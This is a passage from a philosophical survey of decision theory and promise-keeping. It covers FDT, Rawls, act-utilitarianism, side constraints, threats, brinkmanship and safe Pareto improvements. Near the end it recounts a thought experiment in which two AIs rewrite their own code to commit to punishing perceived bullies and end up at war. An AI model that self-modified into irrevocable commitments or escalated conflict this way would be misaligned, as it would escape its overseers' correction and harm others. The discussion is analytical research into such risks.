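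Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly on the grounds that its agents get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on which agents are compared. Among travellers already in town, those who refuse to pay are $1,000 better off, but among all those who asked for a lift, those who would pay do far better. Schwarz accepts that the wider comparison is reasonable where it reflects an agent's own dispositions, and that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime in a world like ours by following FDT. He still thinks its recommendations are wrong.

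Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, similarly complains that authors across the field often claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. One of his examples is *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), which introduced FDT to the readers of a leading philosophy journal. Sjölander proposes measuring a theory's performance by what would happen if a whole population had to follow it.

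Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to what they call fair problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They admit they can't yet define fairness precisely. The restriction deals with some weak objections, such as one in *Functional decision theory: not even wrong, also wrong* (2026), which imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. As a commenter there points out, someone could punish the followers of any theory.

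Schwarz also suggests a simpler way to get cooperation, by giving a follower of CDT different desires. A prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own will stay silent. A traveller who would hate cheating his rescuer more than losing $1,000 will pay, and a driver who reads faces can see that he will. As with MacIntosh's reading of Gauthier, this changes the payoffs, so it doesn't show that a selfish traveller should pay. But as a design for a trustworthy agent, changing the desires has fewer problems than FDT.

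### What if this computation had a different output?

An FDT agent who pays has to consider what would have happened if her decision procedure had output "don't pay". But the procedure is a mathematical function, so it could no more have a different output for that input than 6288 + 1048 could equal a different number. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

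Schwarz points out that when mathematicians suppose something false, as in a proof that there is no largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If FDT worked that way, supposing that you refuse to pay would imply both that the driver left you in the desert and that she gave you the car. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about whether unproven conjectures are false, and that people are fairly good at thinking about how others predict them. This reply helps with an agent who hasn't yet worked out what she will do, but it helps less in describing an option she has already rejected.

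MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about which computation a physical process is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and no sign wherever ours shows a minus. The calculator computes the same function as ours if the sign means "positive" there, and a different one if it means "negative". Whether a predictor is running your decision procedure would then depend on how someone chooses to interpret her.

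The 2025 paper *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* avoids impossible suppositions. Its agent is part of the universe it is trying to predict and is uncertain about its own policy, so its choices are evidence about what similar agents will do.

Barnett's policy-based causal decision theory returns to ordinary causation. In the desert, the traveller's policy is a physical arrangement of neurons that causes both the look on his face and what he later does at the cash machine. Barnett has the agent choose the policy and count everything it causes, including the driver's decision. This involves no logical impossibility, since the traveller could have had a different policy. The drawback is that the traveller in town has to treat a past state of his own brain as something he is now choosing, and a follower of CDT would deny that he can choose it. Barnett replies that deciding how to act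 in a problem amounts to deciding what kind of agent to be and to have been.

Barnett's theory also gives different verdicts from FDT in some cases. Suppose a professor writes a decision procedure on a whiteboard and two students each build an agent that follows it. The writing causes both agents' choices, so on Barnett's theory each agent should cooperate with the other. If the professor only writes "build your favourite agent" and the students happen to choose the same procedure, neither agent's policy causes the other's, so on Barnett's theory they should defect. On FDT they should cooperate in both cases.

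### The 2026 proposal: a theory of commitment

Elias Schmied suggests that FDT's defenders have been answering a different question from their critics. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), he notes that everyone would like to have precommitted in cases like the hitchhiker's, and he proposes making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Someone who has made this "great commitment" pays the driver out of loyalty to his past self, while admitting that paying is irrational in the ordinary sense. Schmied thinks this is psychologically possible, as when people decide at night to get up early and then do.

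The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Schmied's page, takes a similar view. He thinks CDT is right about which act is rational, FDT is right about which decision algorithm is rational, and Newcomb's problem shows that the best algorithm doesn't always produce the best act. MacAskill's preferred view, which applies CDT separately to acts, characters and rules, allows the same split. All three views are close to Parfit's view of the hitchhiker.

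Schmied's version is easier to accept than FDT, but it again requires the prior commitment that FDT was meant to make unnecessary. His traveller is relieved that he made the commitment before going into the desert, but the version gives a traveller who never made it no reason to pay. Wei Dai objected in the comments that this gives up too early on a single account of rationality on which people should simply do what is rational. Schmied agreed that it isn't his preferred view, and offered it mainly as a way for the two sides to agree about what to do.

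### Promises to people who can't predict you

This gives a selfish person a reason to keep a promise only if the other party's conduct depends on what he will decide. Suppose the carpenter builds the porch with probability k if the electrician is going to do the wiring, and with probability b if he isn't. With the tradesmen's payoffs, the electrician should do the wiring when k is more than twice b. If the carpenter has no idea what the electrician will do, k equals b. A follower of FDT then cheats, as a follower of CDT would, unless he worries about his reputation.

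It also isn't enough for the carpenter to be accurate. MacAskill points out that a predictor could do well in Newcomb's problem just by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Such a predictor has no model of anyone's reasoning, so on the natural reading of FDT her success is a mere correlation, like the one between smoking and the lesion. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) likewise concludes that FDT perhaps favours taking both boxes when the predictor only sorts people into categories. A carpenter who trusts electricians because they belong to a guild is sorting them in the same way, so FDT gives a guild member no reason to keep his word to this carpenter, even if members keep theirs 95% of the time.

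The driver in the desert is an intermediate case. She detects lies by judging whether the traveller believes his own promise, but she may know nothing about how he decides. Her judgment depends on his decision only because he can predict himself. A traveller who sincerely but wrongly believes that he will pay will get the lift and keep the $1,000.

Trust based on past behaviour is harder to classify. If the electrician kept his word last year by the same reasoning he uses now, a defender of FDT could say that the carpenter's trust depends on that reasoning. MacAskill counts prediction from someone's record as a case where nobody is running that person's algorithm. This disagreement cannot be settled without an account of subjunctive dependence, and most trust between people who know each other rests on such records.

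FDT's argument for keeping a promise also requires that the prediction affect what the other party does. Suppose a second driver, who reads faces just as well, would never leave anyone to die. She asks the traveller to promise her $1,000 for petrol, sees that he won't pay, and takes him to town anyway. On FDT, he should pay the selfish driver but not the generous one. Schwarz's traveller, who hates to cheat people who rescue him, pays both.

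## Promising as a practice, and exceptions made case by case

Most people would say that the traveller should pay the generous driver too, simply because he promised. Some philosophers think this answer is complete. They hold that promising is a practice with its own rules, and that anyone who makes a promise is bound by them, whether or not the other person can predict what the promiser will do.

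### Promising as a convention

David Hume thought that people needed promises to solve the electrician's problem, because gratitude is too weak to make them return help they have already received. His remedy, as Liberman explains in *Consequentialism and Promises* (2020), is a convention. People agree on a form of words for inviting others to rely on them, and stop trusting anyone who uses the words and then doesn't do what they said. Hume therefore explained why people keep promises by the argument from reputation, which gives no reason to keep a promise that could be broken in secret. But he thought the obligation came from the convention, which benefits everyone. Without the convention, the electrician could say in April what he intends to do in October, but he couldn't promise to do it.

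Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, thought his account agreed with Hume's. He separates the reasons for having a practice from the reasons for an act that falls under it, and illustrates the difference with punishment. If a boy asks why a certain man went to jail yesterday, his father will answer that the man robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people put one another in jail at all, his father will answer that it is to keep everyone safe. A judge looks back at what the man did, while a legislator looks ahead to what the law will achieve.

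Rawls treats promises the same way. People have the practice because it lets them plan, and a utilitarian can defend it on that ground. But the electrician's reason for doing the wiring in October is that he promised. He can't defend a breach by pointing to its good results, because the practice exists to take that choice away from him. Similarly, a baseball player may have good arguments for changing the rules, but he can't use them mid-game to claim a fourth strike.

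Rawls thinks people may break some promises. The practice of promising includes excuses, such as that keeping the promise would have had extremely severe consequences, but it doesn't include the excuse that breaking the promise was best on the whole. If someone gave that as his entire explanation, sincerely and with good grounds, Rawls says we would wonder whether he knew what "I promise" means, and we would correct a child who said it.

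Rawls tests an institution by asking how it would work once people knew its rules. In his invented institution of "telishment", officials may frame an innocent man during a crime wave if they think it will do good. Nobody could then tell whether a convict was guilty, or feel safe from being framed. A practice of promising that let people break their word whenever that brought better results would have a similar defect. A promise would let the carpenter know only that, in April, the electrician expected to find the wiring worthwhile.

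This shows which excuses the practice accepts, but someone can know the rules and break his promise anyway, as a card cheat does. Rawls needs more than the definition of a promise to explain why he shouldn't. Liberman notes that Rawls supplied it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which argues that someone who voluntarily accepts the benefits of a fair practice and then breaks its rules is free-riding on everyone who keeps them. That describes the electrician well, since he got his porch only because people can usually trust promises. But the argument won't persuade the Foole, because it appeals to fairness, which he doesn't care about.

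### Could act-utilitarians promise each other anything?

An act-utilitarian judges each act by whether its own results are best. D. H. Hodgson argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that if everyone decided this way, and knew that everyone else did, their promises would be useless.

His argument doesn't depend on anyone wanting to cheat, so it applies even to two charity directors who agree completely about what does the most good. Suppose they need to meet, Leeds and York would do equally well, and they can't speak again before the day. Ann promises Beth that she will be in Leeds. Ann will go there only if that has the best results, which it does only if Beth goes there too. Beth knows this, so she will go to Leeds only if she thinks Ann expects her there. The promise gives neither of them a reason to expect the other in Leeds, because it doesn't change what would be best unless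 one of them already believes it. Ordinary people avoid this problem by assuming that someone who has made a promise feels bound to keep it.

An MIT instructor points out, in lecture notes reproduced in Peped's *Summary* (2015), that act-utilitarianism could be true even if Hodgson is right, because his argument would show only that people shouldn't always live by it.

Peter Singer's reply to Hodgson, *Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?* (1972), argues among other things that truth has a built-in advantage, because there is usually one way to tell the truth and many ways to lie. Suppose a stranger asks which of ten buses goes to the hospital, and there is a 50% chance that he will believe the answer. If he doesn't believe it, he picks one of the other nine at random. A true answer gets him to the hospital half the time, and a lie gets him there one time in eighteen. The speaker therefore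 has a reason to tell the truth, and the stranger can work this out and begin to trust the answer. The MIT instructor objects that some questions have only two answers. With two buses, the stranger reaches the hospital half the time whether or not the speaker lies.

Singer also argued that act-utilitarians would keep promises in order to build up a useful practice. Hodgson thought that people could form such a habit only by resolving not to judge some acts by their results, which would mean partly giving up act-utilitarianism.

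David Lewis gave a simpler reply. According to the abstract on PhilArchive of his *Utilitarianism and truthfulness* (1972), Hodgson tacitly assumed that the utilitarians in his example know only what he put into it. Real people know much more. If Beth knows that people who say "Leeds" have usually turned up in Leeds, she has some evidence to reason from. Lewis was defending a view he didn't hold, since *What Would Lewis Do?* quotes him as calling consequentialism "all wrong as everyday ethics". *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, a book chapter on the dispute, argues that this kind of reply begs the question, because a record of kept promises could never have built up among people who had only utilitarian reasons to keep them.

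That objection matters for a society starting from nothing. People who weigh consequences today live among others who already keep promises, so Lewis's reply covers them. A smaller worry is how much others can learn from their promises. Singer suggests that a promise could be a true statement that the speaker strongly expects to do as promised, given the harm of disappointing the listener. The MIT instructor doubts that this gives the listener much more than "I'll do it if I still think it best", and a carpenter deciding whether to spend a week on a porch would want more than that.

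### Rule worship and collapse

J. J. C. Smart had the opposite complaint, that philosophers who judge acts by rules give the rules too much authority. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, Smart (1956) imagines a rule that gives the best results in 99% of cases. Following it makes sense for someone who is in a hurry or can't trust himself to be impartial. But Smart calls it "superstitious rule-worship" to keep the rule after working out the consequences, when the person is sure he did so impartially and knows that breaking the rule this time will have better results. Smart compares this to steering by an almanac that is right 99 times in 100, after calculating the position directly and finding that the almanac is wrong this time.

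Smart applies this to a promise made on a desert island to a dying friend, who wants his fortune to go to a jockey club. Nobody else heard the promise, and a hospital would do more good with the money. Smart concludes that the rational thing is to give it to the hospital. He admits that he would probably keep the promise in practice, and that if he broke it, anyone who found out would be rational to condemn him.

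The conclusion depends on how good the calculation is. If the almanac is right 99% of the time and disagrees with the sailor's own sums, his sums are more likely to be right only if he gets fewer than one in a hundred of them wrong. Smart accepts that bias can be a good reason to stick to the rule. He thinks an unhappily married man deciding whether to divorce will probably exaggerate his own misery and underestimate the harm to his children. Someone who wants to get out of a promise is prone to much the same bias.

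Revising the rule to meet Smart's objection may make it redundant. David Lyons argued in 1965 that whenever breaking a rule would have better results, there is a reason to write an exception into it. "Keep your promises" becomes "keep your promises, unless nobody else knows and a hospital needs the money". Once every such exception is added, the rule recommends exactly the acts that an act-utilitarian would choose. In Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), Smart argues that no list of exceptions covers every unforeseen case, so the only adequate rule is to maximize probable benefit.

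Brad Hooker's theory, which Liberman examines, avoids this collapse. According to Hooker, an act is wrong if it breaks the code that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone in each new generation internalized it. A complicated code is harder to teach, so the best code can't contain every good exception. Hooker thinks it would require people to keep promises even when nobody benefits. Promises are often a burden, and people are good at persuading themselves that such promises have become pointless. If the rule released people from pointless promises, nobody could feel secure in relying on a promise.

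Liberman objects that this argument would also rule out excuses that nobody wants to give up, since people are just as good at persuading themselves that they have a more important duty or that they made the promise on false information. She suggests that Hooker could allow these excuses and have other people blame anyone who misuses them. This seems the right answer, because an exception is most dangerous when the person who benefits from it also decides whether it applies. Courts play a similar role when they rule on excuses for breach of contract.

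### Expectations without a practice

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) argues that breaking a promise is wrong because of what it does to the other person. On his view, the electrician should do the wiring because he deliberately led the carpenter to expect it. This doesn't require a practice of promising. Suppose the two men shared no language and came from places where nobody made promises. If the electrician got the carpenter to build his porch by miming that he would do the wiring afterwards, and then walked away, he would have wronged the carpenter in the same way.

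Accounts based on expectations can also explain why a promise binds only once the other person has heard and accepted it, as Liberman notes, drawing on the legal scholar P. S. Atiyah. They seem to cover someone who never uses the word "promise" but deliberately gets others to rely on an announcement, since he has still raised an expectation.

Critics find a circle here like the one that troubled Hodgson. The carpenter will expect the wiring only if he thinks the electrician is obligated to do it, and the electrician is obligated only if the carpenter expects it. Niko Kolodny and Jay Wallace responded in 2003 with a hybrid view based on both conventions and expectations. Scanlon also has difficulty with promises that the other person doesn't believe. In one of his examples, a spendthrift friend asks for a loan and you hand over the money without expecting it back. The friend should still repay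 it, and Scanlon's explanation is that he owes you gratitude for what was really a gift.

Vanberg's partner-switching experiment doesn't decide between Scanlon's and Rawls's accounts of promising, because the people who kept their own word had both created the expectation and made the promise, and either could have been their reason.

### How consequentialists answer

Many consequentialists also base promises on expectations, but they count a disappointed expectation as one harm among others. W. D. Ross imagined a case in which keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for the person it was made to, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else. These totals already include the disappointment and the damage to the practice of promising. Ross thought that ordinary morality allows someone to break a promise only when the difference is much larger.

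Liberman describes several answers. Singer thinks people need only a habit of keeping promises, which gives way when the balance is clearly against keeping one. Henry Sidgwick thought that in ordinary cases hardly any advantage could make up for the harm of breaking a definite engagement. Alastair Norcross tries to explain why we feel Ross is right. In his example, John has promised his dying grandfather to return a stolen statue to an abandoned temple, and on the way a merchant offers to buy it. Norcross thinks John should sell if that would do more good. He suggests we hesitate to say so partly because a man who could bring himself to sell would probably be less committed to his promises in general.

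Liberman's own case is harder to explain away because so little is at stake. Alyssa and Brendan are strangers on a plane that has been stuck on the tarmac for hours. He asks her to promise to write a one-star review of the airline, and she promises. He will never find out whether she wrote it, one more bad review won't affect the airline, and she breaks casual promises so often that breaking another won't change her. Writing it would take a few minutes and remind her of the delay. Liberman thinks Alyssa has at least a weak obligation to write it, which act-consequentialism can't explain, though Liberman grants that committed consequentialists may not share her reaction.

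Consequentialists could instead count keeping a promise as good in itself, which would favour keeping it in many of these cases. Peter Railton objects that consequentialism is supposed to explain moral value in terms of non-moral goods, such as pleasure and friendship, whereas keeping a promise is good only because it shows moral qualities such as loyalty. Michael Smith suggests letting people give special weight to expectations they have raised themselves, but many philosophers think consequentialism has to be impartial. Liberman concludes that promises count against consequentialism without refuting it. People who weigh consequences therefore still need a way to handle cases where their own calculations favour breaking a promise.

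### Acting as if everyone knew

In *Integrity for consequentialists*, Christiano (2016) picks the option whose consequences he likes best. When he considers those consequences, he pretends that picking an option causes everyone to know that he is the kind of person who picks it.

Suppose your friend Clara told you in confidence that she will resign in the spring, and you gave her useful advice. A colleague who wants her job would benefit from hearing early. To use invented numbers, the tip is worth 10 to the colleague. There is a 10% chance that Clara finds out, which would do 40 worth of harm, so the expected harm is 4. Your advice was worth 30 to her, and she would never have asked for it if she had known you would pass on her secret.

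| | Keep the secret | Tell the colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague's gain | 0 | +10 |
| Risk that Clara finds out | 0 | −4 |
| **Total without the added cost** | **0** | **+6** |
| Clara would not have confided in you | 0 | −30 |
| **Total with the added cost** | **0** | **−24** |

A stricter calculation would also drop the 10 and the 4, since there would have been no secret to pass on, and telling would then be worse by 30. Under the rule, both calculations include the loss of a conversation that has already happened. Christiano accepts this, and decides as if he didn't yet know whether his friend would confide in him.

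Christiano doesn't believe that his decision changes what Clara thought of him in the past, but he defends pretending that it does as a good approximation to several real effects. Clara's opinion of him comes from her experience of him and of people like him, his reputation, her reasoning about how he decides, and her reading of his character. He thinks that each of these gives him some reason to act with integrity, and that together they account for her whole opinion. Some of them give him a reason only on a view like functional decision theory.

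Clara's experience of similar people can be a strong reason, though it looks like the weakest of these. Suppose she trusts you because of what she has seen of a thousand people like you. If your breach comes to light, it lowers her estimate of each of you by about a thousandth as much as if she had judged you alone, so the total loss of trust is about the same. Someone who cares about the other 999 has to count all of that loss, but an egoist can ignore nearly all of it, so the rule suits a consequentialist much better than it suits the Foole.

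Christiano also denies that the reason fades steadily as a breach becomes easier to hide. He expects people to react about ten times as strongly to a breach they had a 5% chance of detecting as to one they had a 50% chance of detecting. A breach that is harder to detect takes a larger penalty to deter, people have less other evidence about how the person behaves when unlikely to be noticed, and they find such cheating especially revealing. If someone caught in a breach loses 20 when the chance of detection is 50%, and 200 when it is 5%, the expected loss is 10 both times. This makes Kavka's condition for a worthwhile breach harder to meet, because L grows as q shrinks, up to the limit of what other people can withhold.

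Under this rule, Christiano weighs his promises along with other considerations rather than always keeping them. He says he would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would reveal what he wanted to hide. He thinks firm rules about keeping one's word are too strict, since the people he knows who take promises most seriously hardly ever make them, and also too weak, since an ally bound only by his literal words isn't much better than one with no scruples.

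Christiano's 2013 proposal, to judge a theory by what would happen if it recommended an act, also implies that you should keep Clara's secret. He argued that such a theory can't defeat itself, because by definition any other recommendation would have worse results. It therefore avoids Hodgson's charge against act-utilitarianism. But its recommendations affect how others act only through what people know about the theory, so it gives you little reason to keep the secret if Clara knows nothing about the theory or the people who follow it. The 2016 rule avoids this problem by supposing that she knows about you.

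### Whose opinion should count

Hoffman, in *Taking integrity literally*, endorses something similar to Christiano's rule, but thinks it covers keeping one's word and not integrity of character. He asks what the rule implies for someone thinking of hiding Anne Frank's family in the attic. If everyone knew, the Nazi neighbours would be deeply disappointed, but he thinks their disappointment should carry almost no moral weight. Taken literally, the rule also has a worse result, because the police would know too.

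Christiano answered that you only have to imagine the neighbours learning that you would act subversively *if* you were a dissident, not that you are one. Hoffman replied that even this was dangerous for others to know under the Nazis, because conformist groups distrust anyone with principles. He concluded that a rule based on what other people would think gives way as soon as a violent enough gang demands it.

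Hoffman is right that the rule can't count everyone's opinion. It could count only people who gave you something because they trusted you, which includes Clara but not the police. But then the person who wants to break faith decides who has a claim on him, and he may be biased about that too. To counter bias, Hoffman practises separating what he expects from what he wants. He used to tell friends he would arrive sooner than he did, and he largely stopped by picturing the journey as if he didn't care when it ended.

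### Real constraints and calculated ones

Someone who honestly weighs consequences can still be hard to trust. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, a post on the EA Forum, compares two surgeons in a city short of organs for transplant. Andrew would never kill a patient for their organs because he finds murder abhorrent. Bob would never do it because he thinks the risk of discovery is too great. The post argues that most people would choose Andrew, because Bob might kill a patient after making one large mistake in his reasoning or correctly noticing that nobody would find out this time.

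The post therefore recommends that consequentialists acquire side constraints, which are limits that a person doesn't weigh against results. It adds that a constraint has to feel more or less irrevocable, because otherwise people will suspect that a good enough argument could remove it. The same worry applies to people who follow Christiano's rule, since they may later find an argument that it doesn't apply to their case. The post doesn't say how many constraints to acquire, which depends on how much extra trust they bring and how often they would stop someone from doing what is best.

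A reader asked why Bob shouldn't pretend to be like Andrew. Another answered that people talk openly about their moral views and can read one another well enough to get at least weak evidence. Experiments on detecting lies suggest that people couldn't tell from Bob's face that he was pretending, but the opinions he expresses might reveal it. If a surgeon has written that he spares his patients for the sake of his reputation, they can infer that he might harm them when his reputation is not at risk.

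It is also unclear whether people can acquire a constraint by deciding to. One commenter compared the problem to Pascal's wager, since seeing that a belief would be useful isn't enough to make someone hold it. Kavka's toxin puzzle raises the same difficulty about intentions. According to the post, most people who call themselves consequentialists already have some of these constraints and mainly need to stop overriding them.

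A constraint can be worth having even if nobody else notices it. If a careful person wrongly sees about twenty exceptions for every genuine one, the constraint prevents twenty mistaken breaches along with each justified one. This is worthwhile unless the justified breach would do more good than the twenty mistakes would do harm, so the case for a constraint is weakest for someone who expects a single exception to matter enormously.

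## Threats, brinkmanship and races to commit first

The argument that a person benefits from being someone who keeps promises also supports being someone who carries out threats. Promises and threats both work when the other side expects the person making them to do something she will later have no selfish reason to do. Gauthier gives the example of two farms on one lane. The owners share the upkeep of the stretch they both use, until the farmer further along decides to stop contributing, since the nearer farmer needs that stretch whether or not anyone helps him. The nearer farmer replies that without help he will let the lane go to ruin.

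Suppose the lane is worth 2 to the nearer farmer if both farmers maintain it, 1 if he maintains it alone and 0 if it falls into ruin. If his neighbour gives way with probability d, a policy of making the threat and carrying it out if the neighbour refuses is worth 2d on average, while making no threat is worth 1, so the policy is better when d is above 1/2. But once the neighbour has refused, the farmer gets 0 by carrying out the threat and 1 by mending the lane. An updateless agent who had put d at 90% beforehand would still let the lane fall into ruin, for much the same reason that he would pay the driver who brought him out of the desert.

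### Chicken and the steering wheel

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or dare the other to swerve. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses the payoffs below for two countries that claim the same desert.

| | The other swerves | The other dares |
|---|---|---|
| **You swerve** | you 1, other 1 | you 0, other 2 |
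| **You dare** | you 2, other 0 | you −3, other −3 |

Neither choice dominates here, because each driver does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. If the drivers can't signal to each other, one solution is for each to dare a quarter of the time. They then crash in one of every sixteen meetings on average, and each gets an average payoff of 3/4.

A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window does better, provided that the other driver sees it. He now gets 0 by swerving and −3 by daring, so he swerves and she gets 2. If he throws out his own wheel at the same moment, they crash. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) made famous the idea that a bargainer can gain strength by giving up an option, as long as the other side learns of it in time to give way and believes that she can't undo it. This is precommitment in the strict sense, because the driver can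 no longer swerve and so doesn't need a reason to carry out her threat.

Most people who make threats can't commit themselves as a driver does by throwing away the steering wheel, and without such a commitment nobody believes a threat to do something ruinous to both sides. Schelling's answer was the threat that leaves something to chance. Suppose your steering sometimes jams, and the other driver knows it. If the chance of a jam is r, he gets 2(1−r) − 3r on average by daring and 1−r by swerving, so he should swerve once r is above 1/4. This works even if he knows you would never choose to crash. Brinkmanship means deliberately raising a shared risk, as when two governments in a crisis put their forces on alert and so make it likelier that a panicked officer starts a war neither wants. If both cars have steering that jams independently 30% of the time, they crash 9% of the time even though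 both drivers mean to swerve at the last moment.

### The bomb and the coconut

It can be useful to be disposed to carry out threats, and also to be disposed to ignore them. Parfit combines the two dispositions in a case he uses against Gauthier. Two people live on a desert island, and each can read the other's character. The first turns himself into a threat-fulfiller and keeps threatening to explode a bomb, hoping to make the second his slave. She becomes a threat-ignorer, which is her only way to stay free. This works until, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. She refuses, and he explodes the bomb.

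Gauthier at first accepted that someone disposed to ignore threats would be right to refuse to give in, even knowing that refusing would kill her. She could try to avoid this result by ignoring all threats except disastrous ones, but a threat-fulfiller who could read her character would then make only disastrous threats. Parfit adds that if she may make this exception, a trustworthy person may also make one for promises that would be a burden to keep, and no driver who knew this would give that person a lift out of the desert. He thinks talk of commitment has some appeal for promises, because someone who has gained from being trusted may reasonably accept the burden later, but he sees no comparable reason to die for the sake of a habit that used to be helpful.

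### Retaliating after deterrence has failed

In 1984 Gauthier defended carrying out a nuclear threat that had failed to deter. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, describes a pure case of the problem, in which a leader wants as little harm as possible to everyone, including the enemy. She can't bluff, because the enemy can see her character, and the two countries will never deal with each other again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack does 100 units of harm and retaliation another 100, and that a sincere intention to retaliate cuts the chance of an attack from 20% to 5%. The expected harm falls from 20 to 10, so she should form the intention. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliating doubles the harm without preventing any.

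Gauthier argued that she should retaliate because the expected value of her policy had depended on her willingness to do so. He claimed that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy can't consistently reject the acts it requires. David Lewis disagreed in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). He replied that a person can, because forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are different acts, and the first may be right even if the second is wrong. Parfit adds that the policy only ever needed the intention.

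Lewis applied the same view to the crews of missile silos. If their readiness to retaliate was the best protection for their country, they were right to acquire it, even though it meant being prepared to massacre millions of people for nothing. He saw no need to reach a single verdict on such people. He also thought the paradox had nothing to do with the deterrence the United States practised. The paradox arises only when a sincere intention to retaliate is the best available means of deterrence, and Lewis mentioned other means, such as making retaliation automatic or leaving the enemy unsure what would happen.

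### Whether threats differ from promises

By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind about failed threats. Someone who gives an assurance has to do her part after the other side has helped, whereas someone who makes a threat has to act only if it fails, when she already knows that making it was a mistake. Gauthier's later test is whether keeping to the plan leaves the agent better off than if she had never committed herself. The electrician passes because he ends with 2/3 after doing the wiring, compared with 1/3 without the swap, but the farmer fails because he gets 0 by letting the lane go, compared with 1 if he had never made the threat.

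Gauthier allowed threats, like risky promises, when they belong to a worthwhile policy. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutting can rationally carry out a failed threat if it is still better off than it would have been without the policy. But he excluded what he called apocalyptic threats. Suppose a threat gains 3 when it works but fails once in a thousand times, at a loss of 1,000. It is worth about 2 on average, so the policy would be a good one if judged only by its value beforehand. However, one failure would cancel the gains from 333 successes, so a rational person who had to carry out the threat would normally wish she had never adopted the policy. Gauthier concluded that she couldn't sincerely make the threat, and he accepted that this might leave her unable to save herself from serious misfortune. To separate promises from the worst threats, he had to give up part of the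 policy-level argument, along with some useful promises that might turn out badly for the promiser.

A more obvious difference is that the carpenter wants the wiring done, whereas nobody wants the lane ruined. The carpenter could release the electrician from his promise but probably won't, while the neighbour would release the farmer from his threat immediately. Anyone who cares even a little about other people therefore has a reason to keep promises that doesn't apply to carrying out failed threats. Promises and threats also differ if we ask, as Rawls did, how a practice would work once everyone knew its rules. If everyone keeps their promises, they can trade more, but if everyone carries out their own threats and ignores other people's, they will end up like the two islanders.

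None of this would persuade the Foole, since he doesn't care what the carpenter gains. Threats may even look better to him than promises, because he has to carry out a promise when it works but a threat only when it fails.

### Racing to commit

If the first visible commitment wins, everyone has a reason to commit quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes this danger, mainly for artificial general intelligence. It considers agents that look only at expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. When two such agents meet, each gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. The order in which they learn about each other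 matters more than the actual time at which they commit.

This gives them a reason to commit before they have thought carefully. Kokotajlo points out that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, and that a real agent has to decide how long to study the situation first. Thinking longer may improve its commitments, but it may also learn that the other side has already made some.

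In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies, but they disagree about what counts as bullying. The first thinks that nobody should demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The second prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of a resource, and the first AI can use at most 50 of them. The Nash solution gives each AI 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first 33 and the second 67. If each AI insists on its own standard, the demands add up to 117, and each sees the other as the bully. When they meet many years later, they go to war.

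Kokotajlo argues that an AI's intelligence may not protect it, because the pressure to commit early applies before an agent has become wise enough to resist it. He also thinks the rarity of costly fights among people is weak evidence about AI, since people can't bind themselves for life at will, whereas a program might only need to change its code. He isn't certain that the problem is big. A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that an AI could escape the pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The post now defends only the weaker claim that its method would stop a small overlap between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

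### Conditional commitments and refusing to give in

Programs that can read each other can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma by making their commitments conditional on each other's. This works because both players know they will both defect without a deal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* why Chicken is harder. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver an average payoff of 1. But a driver who is 90% sure that the other will swerve expects 1.5 from driving straight, so they turn down the coin toss. If both drivers are that confident, they crash. Even a driver who expects to lose may claim to expect a win to get better terms.

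Another remedy is to be known for never giving in to threats. Gauthier suggests that threats might be altogether irrational among fully rational people, because the rational response to a threatener may be a policy of resistance. That policy is worthwhile only if the threats that are still carried out are rare or mild enough. Suppose giving in would bring ten demands, each causing a loss of 10, while refusing leaves a 1% chance that someone carries out a threat anyway. Refusing is better only if that threat would cause a loss of less than 10,000. The policy also requires people to agree about what a threat is. Kokotajlo's two AIs go to war because each refuses to give in to what it sees as a threat.

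### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer look for changes that make conflict less harmful without requiring the parties to agree on who should win. In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil, and each leaves the decision to a trusted commission. If both commissions send troops, a devastating war follows. The parliaments can instead instruct their commissions to send only an unarmed leader, who either demands the desert or doesn't, and to treat conflicting demands as if they were as bad as war. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one.

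The commissions then face the same payoffs as before, so they should choose in the same way. A country that would have won the desert still wins it. Where there would have been a war, worth −3 to each country, two leaders now stand in the desert making incompatible demands, which is worth 1 to each. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change that leaves nobody worse off however the original game would have gone. If each commission would have made its demand a quarter of the time, each country's average payoff rises from 3/4 to 1. Neither parliament has to know those odds. The argument assumes that the commissions never choose a plainly inferior option and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way.

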